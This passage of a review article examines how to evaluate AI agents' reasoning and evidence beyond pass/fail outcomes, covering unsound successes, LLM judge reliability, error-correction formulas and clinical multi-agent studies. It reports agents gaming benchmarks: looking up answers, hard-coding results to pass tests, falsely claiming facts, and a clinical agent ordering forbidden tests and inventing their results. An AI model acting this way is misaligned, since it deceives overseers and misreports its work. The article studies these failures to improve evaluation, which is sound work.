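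Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. They are replying to the objection that a success counts however the agent achieved it, and that finding an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability. Their reply seems right for a shortcut that exists only in the test, but one that works just as well on real cases is harder to object to, unless it breaks a rule or harms somebody.

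The most obvious shortcut for an agent is to look up the benchmark's answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total, and used language models to search some of the logs for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases where an agent had located the answers, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of searching, or wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

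Eight cases is few for a detailed analysis that covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the flagged logs by hand, which can expose false alarms but not cases the search missed. They also found that the software supplied with τ-bench for one type of agent included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded all the results from that agent.

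Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat almost exclusively in runs that fail anyway, cheating hardly inflates the score. The same comparison is relevant to several figures that people quote as evidence of unsound success. For example, the 12.6% of MIRAGE runs with fabricated content includes both right and wrong decisions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly describes using logs to check whether an evaluation worked as intended before interpreting its results.

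### Right verdict, wrong records

An agent can also reach a correct verdict by analysing the wrong records. *Testimony from Timelines* (He, Subbalakshmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reports of side effects after COVID-19 vaccination. A system must decide whether the reports support, refute or can't settle a hypothesis such as "after Moderna, pain typically occurs before asthenia" (asthenia is weakness).

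Both symptoms appear in thirty reports. In eight, they appear at the same stage, so those reports don't show which came first and shouldn't count. Pain came first in 18 of the other 22. If the order were random, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.002, so the correct verdict is "supported".

One system counted only the 18 reports that agreed with the hypothesis and discarded all the contrary evidence. It still returned the correct verdict, because 18 out of 18 is also statistically significant. If it had kept all 30 reports, the p-value would have been about 0.18, which is not significant, and the verdict would have been wrong.

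The main test has 1,500 hypotheses. A system built on two Qwen2.5 models gave the correct verdict for 57.7% of them, but only 0.41 of those verdicts rested on the right denominator, meaning exactly the set of reports that should count. It therefore got both right for about 23% of the hypotheses. He and colleagues ran the same kind of system on other models, with and without a codebook that explains which reports count. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that rested on the right denominator:

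| Model | Without codebook | With codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The scores without the codebook partly measure whether a model guessed the researchers' conventions. Another statistician might treat ties differently, so a model that includes them without having seen the rule isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The smaller models still often used the wrong reports when they had the codebook, and not knowing the conventions can't explain those errors. The standard is strict even then, since one extra report makes a denominator wrong.

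### Flawed steps and lucky speedups

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* grades written reasoning instead of evidence. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered maths problems, science questions and questions that combine facts from several articles. Three LLM judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a correct answer counted as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8. Of the correct answers, 50% of Mistral's were flawed, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. Qwen's rate was 83.8% on the multi-article questions.

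In the paper's example, a model works out 15% of 80 by proposing to multiply by 0.2, then writes that 80 × 0.2 is 12. The answer is correct because the second mistake cancels the first. However, the cutoff is stricter for short answers. One completely wrong step makes a four-step answer flawed, with an average score of 0.75, but not a six-step answer, with an average of 0.83. The models also had no tools and investigated nothing, so the rates provide little information about how agents gather evidence.

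*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 54 tasks to speed up vLLM or SGLang, two programs for running language models. Each task names a bottleneck that a human engineer has already fixed. The agent succeeds on the hard measure if its version is at most 5% slower than the engineer's. A judge model then compares the two sets of changes. If the agent changed unrelated code or made no real optimisation, the success counts as a "lucky win".

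Across the four agents, 15 of 100 successes were lucky wins. Claude Code had seven of them, and three of the four agents had none on SGLang. In one lucky win, the agent matched the engineer's speed by hard-coding the dimensions of some data. The language model the program was running then produced garbage, and its accuracy fell from 32% to 0%.

An accuracy test could catch that failure without any judgement about the agent's reasoning. Other lucky wins may be good improvements to a different part of the program. If the engineer's fix improved speed by less than about 5%, a change that did nothing could count as a success. Nangia and colleagues hadn't compared their judge's decisions with those of human experts, so the figure of 15 is provisional.

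### Why an average would mislead

It would be easy to average these rates, but they measure different things:

| Study | A correct result is unsound if the agent... | Share of correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatrath and colleagues | took a prohibited shortcut | 6–20% |
| *Beyond Task Completion* | failed any of six conditions | 27–78% |
| He and colleagues, with codebook | did not use exactly the right reports | 0–60% |
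| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | wrote steps that averaged below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Nangia and colleagues | improved speed without addressing the named bottleneck | 0–43% |

The same run could pass one of these tests and fail another. The refund agent falsely claimed that the customer had no earlier refunds, so its success would be corrupt under the six conditions. It would also fail a test that required exactly the right records, but it would pass a test for prohibited shortcuts unless somebody had thought to prohibit judging a request by the account's age.

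The rate of corrupt successes also depends on how many conditions a success must meet. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of failing each condition, 5% of its successes would be corrupt under one condition and about 26% under six. Under the luck formula, rates also differ between tests because some tests have labels that are easier to guess.

Some studies don't measure how many correct verdicts rest on unsound work. MIRAGE, for example, reports average decision accuracy and average reasoning accuracy separately. Decision accuracy was higher in 22 of 24 combinations of model and domain, which suggests that some correct decisions had poor reasons. The two averages aren't enough to calculate how many, because some of the poor reasoning might come from runs with wrong decisions.

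The clinical audit is probably the most useful guide for an organisation that wants to rely on an agent. It used recent systems, real records and rules that clinicians wrote in advance, and its measure doesn't count missing steps. Even at its lowest rate, about 60 of every 1,000 correct verdicts involve a prohibited shortcut. Those verdicts do no immediate harm because they are correct, but the agent may use the same shortcut on a patient for whom it gives the wrong answer.

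### Model strength

Stronger models seem to reach correct verdicts through unsound work less often, but the relationship is uneven. The clearest evidence is in He and colleagues' study, where the two frontier models always used the right reports for their correct verdicts once they had the codebook. GPT-5 also had far fewer corrupt successes than Mistral Large 3. In the clinical audit, Claude Opus 5 took prohibited shortcuts less often than Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.4 had about half the gap of GPT-5.4-mini.

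Google's models don't fit this pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a smaller gap (11.9 points) than either the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash (13.9) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (14.8), though all three had almost the same accuracy. Across the 16 clinical systems, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the gap is only about −0.36. Qwen was relatively strong among the small models but had the most flawed answers. The paper suggests this may be because Qwen writes longer explanations, which offer more opportunities for error.

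The software around the model complicates these comparisons. Nangia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two coding agents. On SGLang, three of its seven successes in Claude Code were lucky wins, compared with none of its twelve in TRAE-Agent. In the clinical audit, the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models ran in their makers' own software, while the six open-weight models shared one framework. Differences between the three companies' gaps could therefore reflect either the models or the software. But when Chatrath and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three frameworks on 148 cases, its process score varied only from 66.6% to 66.9%. More reasoning didn't clearly help either. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high effort increased its output by 72%. Its process score rose from 65.0% to 69.7%, which could be due to chance, and its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

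## Whether judges can score reasoning reliably

Most of these rates come from LLM judges, so they are only as accurate as the judges. If a judge misses half of an agent's prohibited shortcuts and raises no false alarms, the agent will seem to take half as many shortcuts as it does.

### How evaluators test a judge

The usual test is to have experts label a sample and count how often the judge gives the same label. Raw agreement can mislead when most items are sound. Suppose experts find 10 unsupported claims in a sample of 100. A judge that passes every claim agrees with them 90% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

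kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each flagged claims at their usual rate but picked them at random. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement with the experts, so its kappa is 0. Another judge might flag 10 of the 100 claims, including 5 of the 10 that the experts flagged. It also agrees with the experts on 90 claims, but its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

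Kappa still depends on the experts being right. An evaluator can avoid this by planting faults. The evaluator takes a sound trajectory and edits one step, so the type and location of the fault are known. The judge should also grade the clean original, because a judge that flags everything will catch every fault:

discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of clean originals flagged

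*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this method to a simulated refund desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then introduced one of six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six types left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the faults in each of these four types, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so it could not distinguish the two. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean one.

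When the larger judge was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. However, it rarely checked the reply against the steps. The program had added an invented promise or claim to the reply in 50 runs, and the judge caught only nine of them. In one that it missed, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps and called the run clean with 92% confidence.

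### Ranking systems and finding faults

Developers of benchmarks for research reports often validate their judges differently, by asking experts which of several reports they prefer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this for a benchmark of computer-science questions. They measured the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For systems' average scores, the correlation was between 0.40 and 1.00, depending on the calculation and on whether they kept only cases where the experts agreed. For single reports, it was only 0.25 to 0.36.

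Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose one agent makes five unsupported claims per report and another makes ten, and a judge has a 20% chance of detecting each one. On average, it will flag one claim per report for the first agent and two for the second. Over enough reports it will rank the agents correctly, even though it misses 80% of the unsupported claims. It will also flag nothing in about a third of the first agent's reports (0.8⁵ = 33%). A developer could use such a judge to choose between agents, but a shop couldn't use it to decide whether to trust a particular verdict.

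### REFLECT

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice single faults in the work of research agents. They collected trajectories and reports, and had a language model rewrite one step or passage of each to introduce a particular fault. The rest stayed the same. Two annotators then checked that each edited version contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their kappa was 0.86. The benchmark contains 472 pairs:

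| Where the fault is | Types of fault | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeating searches without progress, reviewing results without noticing gaps, omitting evidence, inventing evidence | 140 |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition, entering a wrong value, getting irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, stating something no source contains | 132 |
| Report | Incomplete coverage, drifting off topic, bad citations, missing evidence, fabrication, poor expression, incoherence | 200 |

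Many of the edits are subtle. One changes "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertiliser, and another swaps two citation numbers.

Fourteen judges scored the original and the edited version separately. A judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a higher score. These are the results for six of the judges, in percent:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
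| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge reached 55% in any of the three categories. Ties count as failures, so this isn't the same as doing no better than a coin toss. A judge that rates both versions 4 out of 5 every time would get 0%, and ties like this probably explain Qwen3-32B's result for reasoning. Some ties are also reasonable. One edit only changes "admits" to "admit", and a sensible grader might not lower a report's score for that.

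The grounding results are harder to excuse. GPT-5.4 noticed 10 of the 11 cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 20 of the 54 where it cited the wrong source or stated something that no source contained. An unsupported-claim share is supposed to count these grounding faults.

Judges did better when they graded one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by similar amounts. The judges were shown the step or passage that had been edited, so part of the gain may disappear in a real audit, where nobody knows which one to look at. Grading whole trajectories worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

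### Why benchmark authors report higher agreement

Benchmark authors usually report better figures for their own judges. Hwang and colleagues list several, including a kappa of 0.72 for DeepResearchGym, 75% agreement for ResearchQA and 71.3% for DeepResearch Bench. The experts for DeepResearch Bench agreed with one another only 68.4% of the time, so the judge could hardly have agreed with them more often.

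These judges had an easier task. Reports by different systems can differ in dozens of ways, so a judge can agree with an expert about which is better without noticing any particular error, whereas the pairs in REFLECT differ in only one place. Narrow questions also help. Gritta and colleagues' judge, which almost always agreed with people, answered yes-or-no questions about single steps rather than rating the whole trajectory. And some checks test whether the cases a judge flagged were real but not how many it missed, as when reviewers read only the corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged.

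The results also depend on what the judge sees. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in the trajectories of agents that work with medical records, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models then judged the trajectories with different amounts of information. The table shows their average discrimination and how often they flagged a clean trajectory:

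| What the judge saw | Faults that left the answer unchanged | Faults that changed the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the records those calls returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's written reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The returned records made a large difference because a judge needs them to check a reported value. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number more convincing.

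When the judges could see everything, their discrimination across all the faults was 0.75, which looks much better than REFLECT's results. But the clinical trajectories were at most eight rounds long, and most of the faults broke a clear rule. Misreported values, the fault closest to an unsupported claim, were again the hardest to catch. A majority vote of the six judges flagged only 35% of them. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but passed the trajectory anyway.

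### When the experts are wrong

A judge that disagrees with an expert may be right. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports. Each specialist wrote questions about a field they had published in and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. They had altered 120 to make them false and chosen the other 23 because a cited source clearly supported them.

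The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Even if they misjudged all 23 supported claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones. A benchmark that treated their labels as correct would have penalised any judge for rejecting those false claims.

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which each label has a written rationale and can be changed. When an AI verifier's verdict differs from a label, the verifier submits its verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the two rationales and changes the label if the verifier's rationale is stronger. The benchmark scores the verifier only after this audit. After three rounds of audits by the specialists, with stronger verifiers in later rounds, accuracy on the known-answer claims reached 90.9%.

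In 40 of the audited cases, the specialist was wrong and the verifier right, and the specialist switched to the right answer in 32 of them. In another 23, the specialist was right and the verifier wrong, and the specialist switched to the wrong answer in only four. In the remaining 16 errors, both were wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. An audit can therefore find mistakes only where the two disagree, and repeated audits might shift the labels towards the verdicts that verifiers tend to give. Huang and colleagues plan for experts to recheck the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

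They also reviewed disagreements between their verifier and the labels of older benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, this raised the verifier's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher estimate may be somewhat too high, because reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the verifier and the label were both wrong.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate it reports. This takes two numbers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real faults that it flags (not to be confused with a verdict's sensitivity to altered evidence), and its specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. The rate it reports is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

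observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 30% of an agent's claims as unsupported:

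| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) | 29% |
| 0.8 | (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) | 17% |
| 0.7 | (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms (sound claims that the judge flags) could alone explain every flag. A published finding that 30% of claims are unsupported therefore means little unless the researchers also report their judge's false-alarm rate.

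People have to label a sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged claims, r is the corrected rate, and s and c are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ faulty and m₀ sound claims. With 1,000 judged claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the corrected rate in the first row is 29%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

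The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero, and it is of little use when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If such a judge flags no failures, the true failure rate could still be high unless people have measured the judge's sensitivity on similar cases and can use it to set an upper limit.

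Comparing two agents is riskier still, because a judge may find one agent's errors harder to spot. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice biology questions, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity widened this false gap to 33 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

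A corrected rate also doesn't show which claims are faulty. If 1% of trajectories contained a fault, only 25% of the warnings from Ghafouri's best judge would be correct.

### Adding code checks

Evaluators can also reduce judges' errors by adding automated checks. Where an agent leaves structured records, a program can check many of its steps without interpreting any text. Ghafouri wrote a rule-based checker that confirms, for instance, that the agent looked up the right patient and read the required laboratory result before placing an order. The checker caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

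Combining the checker with the judges works because they miss different errors. The checker caught all the skipped laboratory tests and 70% of the misreported values, but it missed every order with the wrong medical code, all of which the judges caught. However, Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the clean trajectories, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms the checker would raise in practice.

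Rules can easily be too strict. Mohammadi's original rules missed all 50 cases where the agent called the wrong tool. A rule requiring a fixed sequence of calls caught them all, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that had passed the other rules.

*OmniStepBench* (2026) uses rules to select suspicious passing scores for a second judge to review. The second judge found 143 scores that the record did not support, often because the first judge had mistaken plausible text for completed work.

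### Evidence-first verification

A judge can make unsupported claims just as an agent can. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Sauron, a system that must support each verdict with checked evidence. One model investigates the trajectory and the final state of the environment through small queries. To rely on a fact, it must submit a claim and the location of the source. The system retrieves the source and checks the claim against it. A program compares exact values, while a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage assesses anything that needs interpretation. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and stores those claims with the verdict so that people can review them.

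In one task, an agent had to update a spending report. A criterion required the total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. Sauron found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved, so it marked the criterion as unmet.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, from 100 runs of a personal assistant. Its F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest existing system, and it cost 23% less. They also planted faults in other runs:

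| System | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full trajectory | 74% | 7% |

The other two systems could also see the trajectory, so access to it doesn't explain Sauron's whole lead, but it still matters a great deal. Removing the trajectory from Sauron lowered its F1 by 0.15, while switching off the checks on claims lowered it by only 0.03 and saved 40% of the cost. Replacing the program's exact comparisons with a model made no difference.

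Real errors were harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, a set of agent trajectories in which people had marked the errors, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol located 73% of the errors in general-assistant tasks and got both the location and the type right for 44%. In programming tasks, the figures were 43% and 10%. These results were still better than those of the two rival judges.

Sanayei and colleagues also read all 65 cases where Sauron disagreed with the human labels on the personal-assistant tasks. Of these disagreements, 62 were about how to read the criterion and three were about the evidence. Most often, Sauron marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, while people thought the agent had satisfied it overall. For tasks like these, clearer criteria would probably remove more of the remaining disagreement than a better search for evidence would.

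## Whether process scores add anything to outcome and cost

A process score is useful as a predictor only if it improves on predictions made from outcome and cost. A team already knows whether each run passed its visible check and how much it cost. If long, expensive runs usually end badly, the team can flag them without paying for a judge to read them. Even a judge that finds every fault may therefore add little to what the team knows.

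### Incremental validity

Psychologists face the same problem when somebody proposes a new test. They ask whether it predicts anything that the existing tests miss, and call the improvement its incremental validity. For an agent's process score S, this is

incremental value of S = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

Here E is a consequence the team cares about but can't see yet, T is the visible outcome, and C is the cost. The function m measures how well the information after the bar predicts E. A common choice for m is AUC, here the probability that a good run scores higher than a bad one.

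In the refund case, E could be whether the carrier later admits losing the parcel, T whether the refund went through, and C the number of tokens the agent used. Suppose shorter runs are more often right, and a judge scores runs only on how short they are. The judge's scores would correlate with E but add no information, because C already measures run length.

### Tests for unfixed bugs

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured this quantity for agents that write software tests. Each agent received a program with a bug and had to write a test that fails because of the bug and would pass after a repair. The agents, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, could read the code and run their tests but couldn't see the repair. They produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from seven Python projects.

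The visible outcome came from running each submitted test once on the buggy program. The cost covered tokens, time and the number of turns. The hidden consequence depended on the real repair, which neither the agents nor the judges saw in the main experiment. A good test had to pass after the repair, give the same result when run again, and keep failing after an unrelated change to the buggy program. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the buggy program, 208 met this standard. Most of the others failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the bug.

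Yan and colleagues had five judges rate every trajectory from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as grounding and specificity, and averaged the ratings to get a process score. They then used a statistical model to predict which tests were good, and always evaluated it on a project they had left out when fitting it.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Added to outcome and cost | Added to outcome, cost and eight counts |
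|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

Adding process scores from any of the four smaller judges to outcome and cost produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Adding the 32B judge's scores raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, a gain with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.095. This means the model would rank a good test above a bad one about 88% of the time instead of 83%.

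The smaller judges may still have added a little, since their estimated gains all fall just below 0.024, which is about the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect. But the 32B judge beat each of them in a direct comparison, and the pattern was similar in a second model family, Gemma 3, where the 27B model added 0.049 and the 4B and 12B models added almost nothing. The gain also depended on the rubric. Of three published trajectory metrics that Yan and colleagues tried, two added 0.053 and 0.034, and the third added nothing.

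### Can simple counts replace the judge?

In the last column of the table, the baseline also includes eight simple facts about each run, such as how many files the agent read and whether it ran its own test. With these facts added, the 32B judge's contribution fell to 0.020, and the more cautious of its two intervals includes zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that logging these facts gives a team most of what the judge adds.

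Their figures don't quite support this. If the counts carried the same information as the judge, adding them to outcome and cost should have raised the AUC by several points, but it rose only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge added less once the counts were included because the full model did worse (0.847) than the model with the judge and no counts (0.876). Extra variables can lower the AUC in this way when they fit the projects used to build the model but predict poorly on a new one. Logging the counts is sensible and takes little effort, but the experiment doesn't show that they can replace the judge.

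### Telling the judge the outcome

Many evaluation systems show the judge how the run ended. Yan and colleagues tested the effect by giving the 32B judge the same trajectories with an added sentence stating the result of the visible check. The AUC of the judge's score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831.

The sentence given to the judge ruled out 533 of the 1,255 runs, because a test that didn't fail on the buggy program couldn't be good. It did not make the judge better at reading trajectories. When the baseline already contained the outcome, the informed judge added 0.056, hardly more than the uninformed judge's 0.050. A team that looked only at the score's AUC would credit the judge with information the team had supplied. A false hint can also mislead a judge that gathers its own evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 database rows had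 been moved correctly but still failed the run, deferring to a false cue from a supposed expert.

Showing the 32B judge the real repair made no clear difference, and neither did hiding everything the agent's tools had returned. As Yan and colleagues point out, a judge that scores equally well without the tool outputs may be relying on the agent's own account of its work.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

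The gain of 0.050 is an average over very different agents. The 32B judge added 0.110 on the 4B agent's runs, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on the 8B and 14B agents' runs, neither distinguishable from zero. Outcome and cost predicted the results of the 4B agent, the weakest, poorly (AUC 0.652) and those of the other two well (0.862 and 0.836), so the judge had more room to improve the prediction for the 4B agent.

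The same thing happened among the 722 tests that ran and failed, where the visible outcome doesn't separate good tests from bad. The judge added 0.103 to cost alone for these tests. Of those with above-median process scores, 42.0% were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Fraud investigations often have no visible check at all, so a process score may be more useful there, although an experiment on software tests can't establish that.

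A high AUC may also mean only that a score separates hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score. In one of the paper's datasets, such a predictor reached an overall AUC of 0.945.

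Yan and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task with the same visible outcome, where one test was good and the other bad. The judge scored the good one higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9 and the same in 11. The judge therefore detected something about individual runs, but the sample is small. Using the score to pick the best of several attempts at a task gained almost nothing, but it was more useful for filtering. When a team discards half the runs, adding the score raises the share of good tests it keeps from 93.3% to 97.1%, or about eight more of the 208.

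These results are hard to generalize to today's agents. All the agents and judges were small open models, the task was always the same, and 91% of the good tests came from two projects. A frontier model might be a much better judge than the 32B one. But the judge added less when the agents in the experiment were stronger, so it is unclear whether the gain would grow or shrink if both agents and judges improved.

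### The optimization paradox

A developer might also use process scores to choose the parts of a system. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this on the cases of 2,400 real patients from one hospital who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis. They divided diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results, and naming the disease. Eight models did all three jobs on half of the cases. The researchers then built a "Best of Breed" system from the model that scored best at each job. GPT-4o ordered the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted the results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

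On 1,190 new cases, this system did well on the process scores that had guided the choice but diagnosed only 67.7% of patients correctly. The best of the 26 multi-agent systems reached 77.4%. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two jobs and GPT-4o for the diagnosis.

| | Best of Breed | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-to-test ratio | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Laboratory values interpreted correctly | 85.5% | 82.8% |
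| Coverage of recommended examinations and tests | 46% | 71% |
| Cases with invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |

Bedi and colleagues call this an optimization paradox, but much of it comes from the first row, the coverage-to-test ratio. This is the share of recommended kinds of examination and test that the agent ordered, divided by the average number of requests per patient, so an agent can score well by ordering little. To exclude agents that did so by hardly investigating, the researchers had required coverage above 50% when choosing the test-ordering model. GPT-4o met that requirement when it worked alone, but coverage fell to 46% in the assembled system.

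Coverage alone would have been a better guide to diagnostic accuracy. Across all 34 systems, the ratio was almost unrelated to accuracy (rank correlation −0.06), while the correlation for coverage, based on the paper's results tables, was about 0.53. The second process score was also a weak choice, because it measured only whether the model correctly labelled each laboratory value as high, normal or low. A model can do that and still lack the scan that would settle the diagnosis.

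Neither score reflected the most alarming failure. When GPT-4o stopped too early, Gemini often tried to order the missing tests itself, which it wasn't allowed to do, and then invented the results. This happened in 165 cases. The most accurate system got 174 cases right that Best of Breed got wrong, and 81 of those involved invented results. Checking whether the records supported each claim could have revealed the invented results before anyone looked at the diagnoses.

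A poor choice of model to order the tests probably explains much of the deficit. All seven multi-agent systems in which GPT-4o ordered the tests scored below 72%, including one made up entirely of GPT-4o. Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different companies work badly together, which may also be part of the explanation, since Gemini diagnosed much better when it also ordered the tests.

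The experiment therefore shows that these two process scores were a bad basis for building a system, but it is weaker evidence about process scores in general. It compared whole systems, so it doesn't show whether a score could identify which patients an agent had misdiagnosed. Better coverage wouldn't prevent every misdiagnosis either. In one case from *ClinVerse* (2026), a simulated clinic for testing medical agents, the agent gathered most of the evidence but overlooked signs of poor blood supply to the heart and diagnosed only "dyspnea and dry cough".

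### Checking the evidence before the diagnosis

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower process score in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They wanted a hospital to accept an agent's safest diagnoses automatically and send the rest to a doctor. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and prepared a diagnosis.

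Before the agent submitted the diagnosis, the system hid both the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The same model then read only the evidence and rated whether it was sufficient for a diagnosis, on five levels from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The score uses the probability p that the model gives each level:

sufficiency = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

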